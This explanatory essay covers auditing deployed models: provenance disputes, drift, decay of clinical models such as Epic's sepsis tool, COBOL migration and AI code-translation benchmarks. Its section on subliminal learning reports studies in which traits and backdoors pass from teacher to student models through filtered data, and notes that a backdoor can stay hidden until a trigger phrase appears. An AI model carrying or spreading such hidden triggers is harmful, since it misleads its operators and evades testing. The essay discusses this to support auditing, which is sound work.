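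Some services supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 "shadow" services, which offer well-known models through unofficial channels. Two that claimed to run OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These findings aren't evidence that established providers do the same.

With a public model, the customer can use the published weights as the reference. With a private one, such as the "sorter-2" model used by our invented housing office, the customer would need answers it had saved earlier. Comparing those with today's answers could reveal version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the name. It couldn't show whether the service ran the right model to begin with. Saving a few hundred answers on the first day takes almost no effort, and nobody can go back and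 do it later.

None of these tests would help with the oldest buried components, because the tests require either millions of weights or long written answers. The invented bank's loan table has only a handful of numbers, and two statisticians working independently could both arrive at 14 points for owning a home. To find out where the table came from, the bank would have to look for the 1987 contract or ask the statistician.

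### Do faults pass from one model to another?

A fault can spread through data that its owner has already withdrawn. In a 2021 study of nearly 1,000 papers, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined three collections of images of people, including DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M. The creators of those two had taken them offline in 2019, but researchers went on using both, often through copies and modified versions with other names. Models trained on the images also stayed in circulation, since withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the weights of models already trained on it.

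Fine-tuning passes on faults because the new model starts with all its parent's weights. Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on faults, even when someone removes every harmful example from the teacher's answers before the student model learns from them. They named this effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love an animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. In one version, which used the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent.

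The effect was fragile. The students were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. The preference weakened or disappeared if the set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In both training and testing, the student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers had the same standing instructions, which told it that it was the model Qwen. Without them, the figure was 12.9 percent.

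In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute that LoRA is necessary, because they produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. One clear case is enough to refute the general claim, but training all the weights may still prevent the effect in the larger models that Nief and colleagues used.

It matters more to an auditor whether the teacher and student must share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) can also pass subliminally. In one experiment, a student improved at counting letters after learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student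 with a different base model from the teacher's scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control.

Tang and colleagues did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of the students developed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two had started from different random weights and seen their data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. The researchers tried thousands of combinations of settings, which helps explain why they detected effects that smaller studies missed. They also got more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, which is a common training method.

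Most of these experiments used harmless preferences for animals, so they don't establish how often a fault like Base-A's would spread in this way. They do suggest that an auditor should worry most about students that share a base model with a faulty teacher. A weight test is least informative for these students because it would link them to the teacher through their common parent, whether or not they had learned from the teacher's answers. The auditor would therefore need a record of the training data.

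### A disputed parent: Solar Open

Governments and companies also care about a model's ancestry for its own sake. Upstage, a South Korean company, released a model with 102 billion weights while competing in a national effort to build domestic AI. According to Upstage's *Solar Open*, the model's description on Hugging Face, the company trained it "entirely from scratch".

At the start of 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of rival company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage might have fine-tuned a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reports that his evidence was a 96.8 percent cosine similarity between the two companies' models in their LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that rescale the signals inside a model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Upstage responded with a verification meeting in Seoul.

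A similarity of 96.8 percent sounds conclusive, but numbers like these can match closely without any common origin. Suppose two unrelated models each have LayerNorm parameters that average 1 and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.18. Their expected cosine similarity is about:

1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

Almost all of that similarity comes from the shared average. Like the engineer's 62 percent, the accusation needed a comparison with other unrelated models.

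Sionic AI later reached a similar conclusion in its own repository, *solar vs glm*. The repository reports that a model known to descend from GLM scored about 1.0 on a different measure, correlation, while an independent model scored about 0.02. It concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another, and recommends more robust tests. The published similarity was therefore poor evidence against Upstage, but that doesn't prove the company's account. Training logs and intermediate copies of the model would be much better evidence, and only the developer can keep those.

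### Recording the policies behind a model

An institution may also need a record of the rules its staff followed when they prepared the training examples, which a list of datasets and parent models omits. Suppose clerks at the housing association labelled 5,000 old letters as urgent or routine when the repairs policy treated damp as routine, and the association later made damp urgent. The labels were correct when the clerks wrote them, but the policy letters-3 learned from them is now out of date.

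In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) proposes linking each training label to the version of the policy that justified it, and each model to the exact labels it learned from. When a policy changes, software follows the links to find the labels that may be out of date. Staff replace those labels and train a new model. Before anyone puts it into use, a separate check compares every remaining label with the current policy.

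The last check is necessary because a missing link can't be detected from the links that remain. Salas tested the system on six invented policy changes, which together invalidated 40 label entries. With all the links in place, the software selected 56 entries for review, including all 40 invalidated ones. Selecting everything under the affected documents would have meant reviewing 120. Salas then deleted one important link for each change, and the software found only 34 of the 40. All six sets of records still looked complete and untampered with, but the separate check caught every omission.

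The test used a small artificial set of policies that the same research programme had designed, so the savings could be quite different in a real organisation. If a computer can cheaply check every label against the new policy, an organisation could do that instead of using the links. The links would be more useful where a person has to judge each case. Either way, the association would have to keep the labels, which many organisations presumably delete once the model works.

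### The objection that only behaviour matters

A sceptic could reply that tenants have no reason to care where letters-3 came from if it sorts their letters correctly, and that the association should replace it if it doesn't, whatever its origin. Testing the model directly certainly gives better evidence of harm than tracing its origin, because a descendant of Base-A may have lost the fault during fine-tuning, and an unrelated model may have the same fault for other reasons.

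Nobody can test a language model on every letter it might receive. Salas compared two models whose training labels contradicted each other in 32 cases. With the policy left out of the prompts, both gave identical answers to all 80 test questions. The wolf experiment shows that a trait can stay mostly hidden when a tester leaves out the usual instructions. A backdoor could also stay hidden until someone used the right phrase. Knowing a model's parents helps the tester decide what to look for. Without the report about Base-A, the association might never have thought to test letters-3 on poor English.

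Auditors also can't tell from a model's behaviour whether an organisation is allowed to use it. The invented railway would face this problem if a court ruled against its camera maker over the images used to train the model.

The sceptic's case is strongest for the simplest components. If the bank's table contained only the three entries described earlier, there would be eight kinds of applicant, and an auditor could check them all in a minute. A homeowner with five years in the same job scores 23 and gets the loan, while an otherwise identical applicant from one of the listed postal districts scores 17 and doesn't. The auditor can see that without knowing who wrote the table, but would need the loan records from the 1980s to find out whether the 6-point deduction ever reflected a real difference in repayment.

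## How long an evaluation of a model stays true

If the invented bank found its loan records from the 1980s, they might show that people in the listed postal districts repaid less often. The bank would then know that the 6-point deduction was accurate in 1987, but not whether it is accurate for this year's applicants. The temporal validity of an evaluation is the period during which its result still describes the system in use. A model can run unchanged for decades after this period ends. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) treats temporal validity as a property of the result, not of the model.

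### Why a result stops being true

A model uses facts about a case, X, to predict an outcome, Y. Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the mix of cases, P(X), from changes in the probability of the outcome given those facts, P(Y | X).

When the population changes, a model's overall accuracy can fall even if it handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose the housing association's letters-3 sorts 95 percent of typed letters correctly and 75 percent of handwritten ones. If 10 percent of the letters are handwritten, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93 percent. If the handwritten share rises to 40 percent, overall accuracy falls to 87 percent. A shift towards typed letters would raise it.

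A change in P(Y | X), which researchers call concept drift, is harder to notice because the cases may look the same as before. In 1987, five years in the same job may have been a good sign that someone would repay a loan. If reliable borrowers now change jobs more often, the bank's 9 points for a steady job predict repayment less well than they did, and the bank finds out only as loans go unpaid.

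A model can also make its own evaluation misleading when people act on its warnings. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of deteriorating, and nurses who see the warnings prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will give similar patients a risk of 20 percent. The nurses may then stop watching such patients closely, and 40 in 100 will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. These avoid the loop, but building them ideally requires data from randomised trials.

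All three changes can affect a held model whose weights stay fixed. A fault in its input data, such as a laboratory switching units, can also affect it.

The provider causes version drift and product drift. In Facchini's example of version drift, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same name and weights but a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Neither kind of drift can happen to a held model, because the organisation that runs it controls both the weights and the software around them. A vendor can cause similar changes in an embedded model by updating the product.

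### The same audit, a year later

Facchini tested for both kinds of provider drift by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Facchini gave each model a short start-up pitch and a few facts about the founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders had 36 names, covering two genders and six origins. Facchini paired each name with six universities, three of them elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three lower-ranked ones in the same countries. Each combination was repeated 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The whole audit took 248,400 calls.

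By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired two of the four original models. A third, from DeepSeek, was no longer available through the hosting service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, the same prompts produced a premium of €12,966. Facchini mainly reports Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By this measure, the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium for French names over white American ones disappeared. Five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, so GPT-4.1 was at least steady over a short period.

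The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Answers about the same founder's name tend to be alike, so Facchini also ran tests that treated the 36 names as the independent units. In those tests, none of the nine effects changed significantly after correction for multiple testing, although a joint test of all nine found a significant change (p = 0.005). Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it. Claude moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but there was only one repeat per model, so nobody knows how much of that was ordinary variation.

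Each of the four successor models had a different pattern of effects from its predecessor. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. For Mistral, the gap in euros fell, but the standardized gap (d) rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less. A bias can therefore seem to have grown or shrunk depending on the measure. Three of the four comparisons span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with any effect of time.

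Facchini then read what six companies promise about changes to their models. Google states no minimum notice for retiring a stable model. The hosting company Together AI promises two to three weeks, Anthropic 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not explain why it gave less than six months. None of the public contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, although large customers may have negotiated better terms.

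### Does the bias belong to a class of models?

The elite premium appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, in models from five companies. In October, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, and found the premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini argues that the whole class of models shares the bias because they learned from similar records of what investors did. An audit, however, only provides evidence about one model on one date, so that evidence no longer applies once the provider replaces the model, even though the bias remains.

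Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a provider's successive models for the same bias, or regulators could require providers to keep fixed versions stable, announce changes and state in every response which model produced it.

The half of the argument about evidence is stronger. Three of the four models were retired within a year, and we don't need a statistical test to see that an audit of a retired model doesn't describe its replacement.

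The half about bias rests on a single, favourable example. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in every model, so its appearance in the 2025 models doesn't test the theory. Its appearance in the newer models is better evidence, but Facchini worked out most of the theory after collecting the data from the first two rounds. The French premium seems to have vanished from GPT-4.1, so other biases may not last. The prompts were also only a few sentences long, whereas a real investor would have accounts and sales figures, and the founder's university might then matter much less. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success.

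Even if the theory is right, knowing the direction of a bias doesn't help much in deciding whether to keep a model, because its size varies between models. Across the six pitches, the average premium ranged from 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude. An auditor can use a record of bias in earlier models to decide what to look for in the next one, but still has to measure the bias in that model.

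### The Epic sepsis model

When a model comes built into a vendor's software, buyers often have only the vendor's evaluation at first. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, a regression with fixed coefficients.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis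 in only 843 of them (12 percent). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis.

Epic and the researchers had evaluated Epic's sepsis model differently; the model itself had not decayed. Epic had counted cases by billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little value to hospitals. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

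A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients shows how much the timing matters. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62 percent when they used only earlier data. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

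Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A model that ranks patients poorly can still be useful. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients at the MetroHealth hospitals in Cleveland received antibiotics sooner with Epic's warning system.

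Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the new version's threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from another system could get very different results.

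In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### How fast deployed models decay

The best recent measurements come from hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

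| What the system predicts | AUC before use | AUC after month 6 | Calibration slope before use | Calibration slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope, b, comes from fitting this line to predictions and outcomes:

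log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the predicted risks are correct on average. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80 percent have a real risk of about 73 percent, and those with a predicted risk of 10 percent have a real risk of about 17 percent.

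In the first six months, the ward system's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Meanwhile, a fixed threshold could have been selecting the wrong number of patients, as it did with the invented electricity company's transformers. Kopanitsa found that worse calibration was linked much more consistently to missing and late data than to changes in the patients.

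Some of this apparent decay may have occurred because staff acted on the predictions and prevented harm, which would make the models appear to overestimate risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that treatment given in response to a prediction changes the outcomes by which evaluators later judge the model. The models in all four systems came to overestimate risk, and the two systems with the largest errors were the ones that prompted staff to act. But those two systems are also used in acute care, where gaps in the data grew most, so Kopanitsa's figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

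We can't derive from such studies a general figure for how long an evaluation stays true. Vela and colleagues found that performance fell in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade. The length of the period also matters. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the AUC of a model trained on the inputs that Epic's sepsis model uses fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is barely better than chance. That is a much larger fall than any of Kopanitsa's systems had in two years, and many of the systems in which models are buried last much longer than a decade.

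### What an evaluation needs years later

Suppose letters-3 sorted 93 percent of its test letters correctly in its first year, and ten years later it sorts 84 percent of a new sample correctly. The drop could come from the model, the letters or the rules for sorting them. If the housing association has kept a working copy of the original model and the original test letters, it can separate these causes:

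1. It runs the saved model on the old letters. If the score is 93 percent again, the copy works as it did. If the model now in use gives the same answers, nobody has altered it in a way that affects these letters.
2. It marks the same answers by today's repairs policy. If the score drops to 88 percent, the new rules account for about 5 of the 9 lost points.
3. The other 4 points then presumably come from changes in the letters that tenants send.

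A working copy includes the model's weights, the program that prepares its inputs, its thresholds and settings, and, for a language model, its standing instructions. The association may also need to preserve the software that runs all this, since ten-year-old code often fails on a new computer.

Logs should record each input exactly as the model received it, because staff often complete or correct records afterwards. If a patient's blood test result arrived an hour after the prediction, an evaluation that includes it will overstate the model's performance. Kopanitsa therefore used only the data available at the time of each prediction. Logs should also record the model's answer, its version and what people did next.

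Facchini's own records were incomplete. Facchini still had the prompts from 2025 and could prove that those sent in 2026 were identical. But the program had not saved the model name that each service returned in 2025, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 public software projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or similar aims, and found that developers did not log standard measures of fairness. Later auditors could calculate those measures only if someone had kept the raw records. Where a law sets a minimum period for keeping logs, that period may be much shorter than the system's life.

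Customers who use a model through a provider's servers can't save its weights, so they depend on the provider to keep them. Among the six companies whose documents Facchini examined, Facchini lists only one promise to do so, Anthropic's, which lasts as long as the company exists. That promise protects against deletion but doesn't give a former customer or an auditor the right to run a retired model. A railway or a tax system could also outlast the company. A customer that expects to need a model for decades could choose one with public weights, such as one of DeepSeek's, and keep its own copy. Otherwise, once the model is retired, the customer has only the answers it saved, which can't show how the model would have handled a new case.

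### Outcomes that nobody observes

An evaluator also needs to know how each case turned out, which is often impossible for people the system refused. Suppose 1,000 people from the postal districts on the bank's list applied for loans last year. The bank accepted 600, of whom 30, or 5 percent, defaulted. The 400 it refused had no loan to repay, so the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all 400 would have repaid, to 43 percent, if none would have.

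The accepted applicants are a poor guide to the others, because the bank used the table to select people with high scores. If the table leads the bank to refuse good borrowers, the repayment records won't show the mistake. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants who scored below 20 and see how many repay. It would probably lose some money, but it would get an unbiased estimate. The representative sample of tax returns behind the IRS's DIF formula serves a similar purpose.

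The same gap can appear even when nobody is formally refused. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If the staff and the model both overlooked a patient with sepsis, and the patient was never treated, the case did not count as a miss.

### When to audit again

An audit at fixed intervals is easy to budget for and to enforce. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. If a model is equally likely to change at any time, an annual audit will find the change six months late on average. Quarterly audits cut the delay to about six weeks but cost roughly four times as much. If the model is stable, most of them will find nothing, and a provider can still replace the model the day after an audit.

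An organisation can instead audit whenever something changes, which Facchini recommends for provider-served models. A retirement notice, a redirected model name or a new version number in the responses would trigger a new audit. Changes inside the organisation matter too. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* advises hospitals to flag every computing change that could affect the data a model receives. For example, switching to the ICD-10 diagnosis codes could make a model trained on the old codes unreliable.

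Triggered audits take little work while nothing happens, but someone has to notice the trigger, and gradual concept drift doesn't happen on a specific date. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no dates for these changes.

Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* argues that adaptive medical AI needs more than a single validation followed by periodic checks. Missing or late inputs can be detected immediately, but the outcomes in Kopanitsa's study took from a day to eight weeks to arrive. When outcomes are slow, a hospital can track an earlier outcome as a substitute. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model built to predict 30-day survival predicts survival to day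 5.

Monitoring takes ongoing work, much of it spent on false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will raise about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05). An organisation that tracks 20 measures this way can expect about one a week, and its staff may start to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of small changes. Monitoring also covers only what someone chose to measure. A monitor that tracked only how much money DeepSeek's models gave to the founders they funded would have missed the growing gap in whom they funded.

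The best mix of checks depends on who controls the model and how soon outcomes arrive. For the housing office's "sorter-2", a program could send the same set of old letters every week and alert staff if the answers change, with a full audit after any confirmed change and at least once a year. The bank's table doesn't need weekly tests, because its numbers never change and loans take years to go bad. An audit every year or two would be enough, with an extra one after a recession or a new lending policy. The railway could require its camera maker to announce every update, then run a train over test track with known cracks before relying on the new version.

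## Replacing a component whose behaviour was never written down

Suppose an audit convinces the invented bank to replace its loan table. The replacement must not break the programs that read the score, but nobody ever wrote down everything those programs expect. Organisations with COBOL systems have faced this problem for decades, and much of what they learned also applies to models.

### Why the old code is still running

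From 1979, the New York Times ran its home delivery on a mainframe application that grew to more than two million lines of COBOL. In *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered*, De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky (2018) describe the project they led to replace it. Most of the application's parts had too few tests to show what they were supposed to do. After more than 35 years of changes, the code was the only complete record of the company's rules for billing, customer accounts and delivery routes, and some of that code was obsolete.

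Old systems also do things that nobody intended but that people now rely on. Engineers at American Express call this behaviour "broken-as-usual". *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) explains that it contradicts the original definition of the product but has become part of it over time. Other programs may also depend on it. The newspaper's application sent out more than 3,500 data files and reports every day, and the project team did not know who received them all. Tracking down the unknown recipients significantly delayed the project.

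The people who could explain the code retire. Jed Wagner began building the US Department of Veterans Affairs' system for tracking appeals in the late 1980s. Thirty years later he was still its only maintainer and planned to retire when the department switched it off, according to Logic's *Jed Wagner on Being the Sole Maintainer of the Veterans Appeals System* (2020).

COBOL is easier to read than its reputation suggests. In Bunk's *Built to Last*, an extract from an essay by the historian Mar Hicks, a retired programmer says that almost anyone with a decent grasp of programming could take over a good COBOL system decades later. But a reader can't tell from the code alone why a program adds 14 points for owning a home.

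The US government is replacing its oldest systems very slowly. For its latest review, published in July 2025, GAO asked 24 agencies for the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, and scored the resulting 69 on attributes such as age, cost and security risk. Of the eleven that scored worst, seven had known security weaknesses. Only three had a plan that included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what would happen to the old system. The Departments of Defense and Energy had no plan for theirs.

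GAO named ten such systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them. H.R. 8408, a bill introduced in April 2026, would make agencies list every legacy system they use and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise*.

### Did COBOL delay unemployment benefits in 2020?

When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, unemployment claims rose to several times their previous record and Congress changed the rules for benefits. Some state systems crashed. Navarrete's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026) estimates what this cost by comparing 28 states whose benefit systems still used COBOL with 22 that had moved to newer languages.

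The outcome is credit and debit card spending relative to January 2020. The statistical method removes fixed differences between states and anything that affected every state on the same day, then estimates how much further spending fell in the COBOL states after the national emergency began on 13 March. The simplest version gives a gap of 4.1 percentage points. However, COBOL states were more likely to vote Democratic, and people there stayed at home more, which would have cut their spending anyway. Adjusting for each state's Republican vote in 2016 reduces the gap to 2.8 points, and with further controls it stays between 2.4 and 2.8.

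Navarrete converts the 2.8 points into a loss of at least $40 billion in economic output. An earlier version of the study, Brookings' *COBOLing together UI benefits*, converted the same 2.8 points into a loss of at least $105 billion, so the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind the conversion. Navarrete also suggests that all 28 states could have modernised for under $500 million, based on one Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million. That estimate is probably far too low. According to Increment, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent $750 million and five years moving its core software off COBOL.

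It is unclear how much of the gap came from the benefit systems. In the COBOL states, the share of first payments that arrived more than 70 days late rose 2.1 percentage points more than elsewhere. But in each of the last six months of 2020, over 15 percent of first payments were that late in both groups of states. The extra 2.1 points looks too small to explain a 2.8-point fall in all card spending. Trouble with filing claims, which the data don't cover, may have added to the effect, or the Republican vote may not fully account for differences in how cautious people were.

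Hicks disputes that COBOL was to blame, and argues that governments had underfunded the systems and their maintenance for years. New Jersey appealed for COBOL programmers but never hired any. Ad Hoc, a government contractor, says in its blog post *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) that the real difficulty was processing online forms from so many people at once.

Hicks's view conflicts with Navarrete's study less than it seems to. Navarrete uses COBOL as a sign of an outdated system, which might also have a poor website or an old mainframe, and accepts that the language can do anything a newer one can. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than other states. The dispute matters for the remedy. If Hicks is right, a state that translates its code into Java and then neglects it will end up with another legacy system. Navarrete's main comparison doesn't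 include what each state spent on maintenance, so it can't show whether underfunding was the underlying cause.

### Rewrite, wrap or replace piece by piece

The most ambitious strategy is to write a new system from scratch and switch to it. The New York Times tried and failed to redevelop its delivery application this way between 2006 and 2009. In 2015 it chose a more modest approach, using a vendor's software to translate the application's COBOL code into Java automatically and keep the existing rules. Managers expected this to cost less than a tenth as much as the failed project. The new application went live a year late, but De Marco and colleagues called the project a success after the application had been in use for eight months.

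A translator doesn't need to know why a rule exists, whereas developers writing a new system have to find every rule and decide whether to keep it. That probably helped the second project, although one company's experience can't prove it. But the translated Java still followed COBOL's conventions, which the team's Java programmers didn't know. Few new programmers wanted to work on it, and adding features remained difficult.

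Wrapping is the cheapest strategy. The old program keeps running, perhaps on software that imitates a mainframe, and newer programs reach it through a modern interface. O'Reilly's *On COBOL* says this buys time but is a poor long-term plan. An organisation that discovers a harmful model may need that time. The bank could wrap its table in a rule that sends every refusal from the listed postal districts to a member of staff. The rule might take a day to write, but any program that reads the score directly would bypass it.

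An organisation can also replace a system piece by piece. A routing program sends all requests to the old system at first, then redirects them to the new one as each function is ready. Engineers call this the "strangler fig" pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and eventually replaces it. Each step is small enough to reverse, but the two systems have to share data until the work is finished. Navarrete notes that some states had trouble running old and new unemployment systems together. The newspaper took a middle course by converting and testing its application in parts, then switching over all at once.

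A model usually can't be replaced function by function, because its weights all work together, but the organisation can move cases to the new model in stages. The bank might use a new score for 1 percent of applicants, then 10 percent, and stop if something goes wrong. For most buried models this is safer than switching every case at once, provided the programs that read the score can handle two versions at the same time.

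### Recording what a system does now

When nobody has written down what a program should do, programmers can use its current behaviour as the standard for a replacement. They run the old program on many inputs, save the outputs, and require the replacement to produce the same ones. Tests of this kind are called characterisation tests.

The newspaper's team set up a separate copy of the mainframe application to supply the expected answers. They tested single jobs and screens first and worked up to the whole overnight run, starting with a fixed day's data and then using each new day's. Testing took 70 to 80 percent of the project's time.

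It still missed a difference that appeared on the first day of live operation, when a subscriber complained that no newspaper had arrived for 147 days. The program that worked out the refund stored the number of days in a field that could hold at most 99. The Java version raised an error and stopped a critical job. When the team tried the same complaint on the mainframe, the mainframe version cut the number short, presumably to 47, calculated the wrong refund and carried on.

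No test had included such a long complaint. If one had, the team would have had to choose between matching the old system and giving subscribers the right refund. Ferenczi and colleagues accept that their own tests preserve bugs in this way. They consider this right for a straightforward migration, where any unexpected difference needs investigating, but they warn that matching the old program shows only that the new one is compatible with it, not that it is correct.

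Mathematical proof is rarely an alternative. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) notes that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, and that the tools that work in special cases can't compare a COBOL program with a Java one. Expert review is possible but takes too long for large systems.

### How well AI translates COBOL

AI companies and mainframe makers disagree about how much AI can help, and both have something to sell. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* says AI can map a system and identify the parts that are safe to move. IBM, which makes mainframes, replied that moving the code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost-prohibitive COBOL modernization*.

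The best independent measurement is Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026). The testing company had each model rewrite working programs in another language, then ran hidden tests of the new programs' behaviour. Ten of the 40 source programs were in COBOL and had to be rewritten in Java. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8 percent of the tests overall. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 68 percent, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, had passed 17 percent.

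Vals AI's summary doesn't give a separate COBOL score, but it can be worked out from the other figures. COBOL counts for a quarter of the total, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 69.8 percent on the rest, so its COBOL score was:

4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8 ≈ 70 percent

The other four leading models scored between 68 and 70 percent. Only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any of the 120 translations between modern languages, and it did so on six. Vals AI has since revised the tests.

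Scores on short exercises can be higher. In *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a small specialised model solved 83.9 percent of a set of COBOL-to-Java problems. Real systems are harder partly because mistakes in them can go unnoticed. *Legacy-Bench*, a test of AI agents on old code by the vendor Factory, found that retrying helped only where the errors were visible. An agent can react to a crash, but a program that calculates a refund for 47 days instead of 147 produces no error for it to react to.

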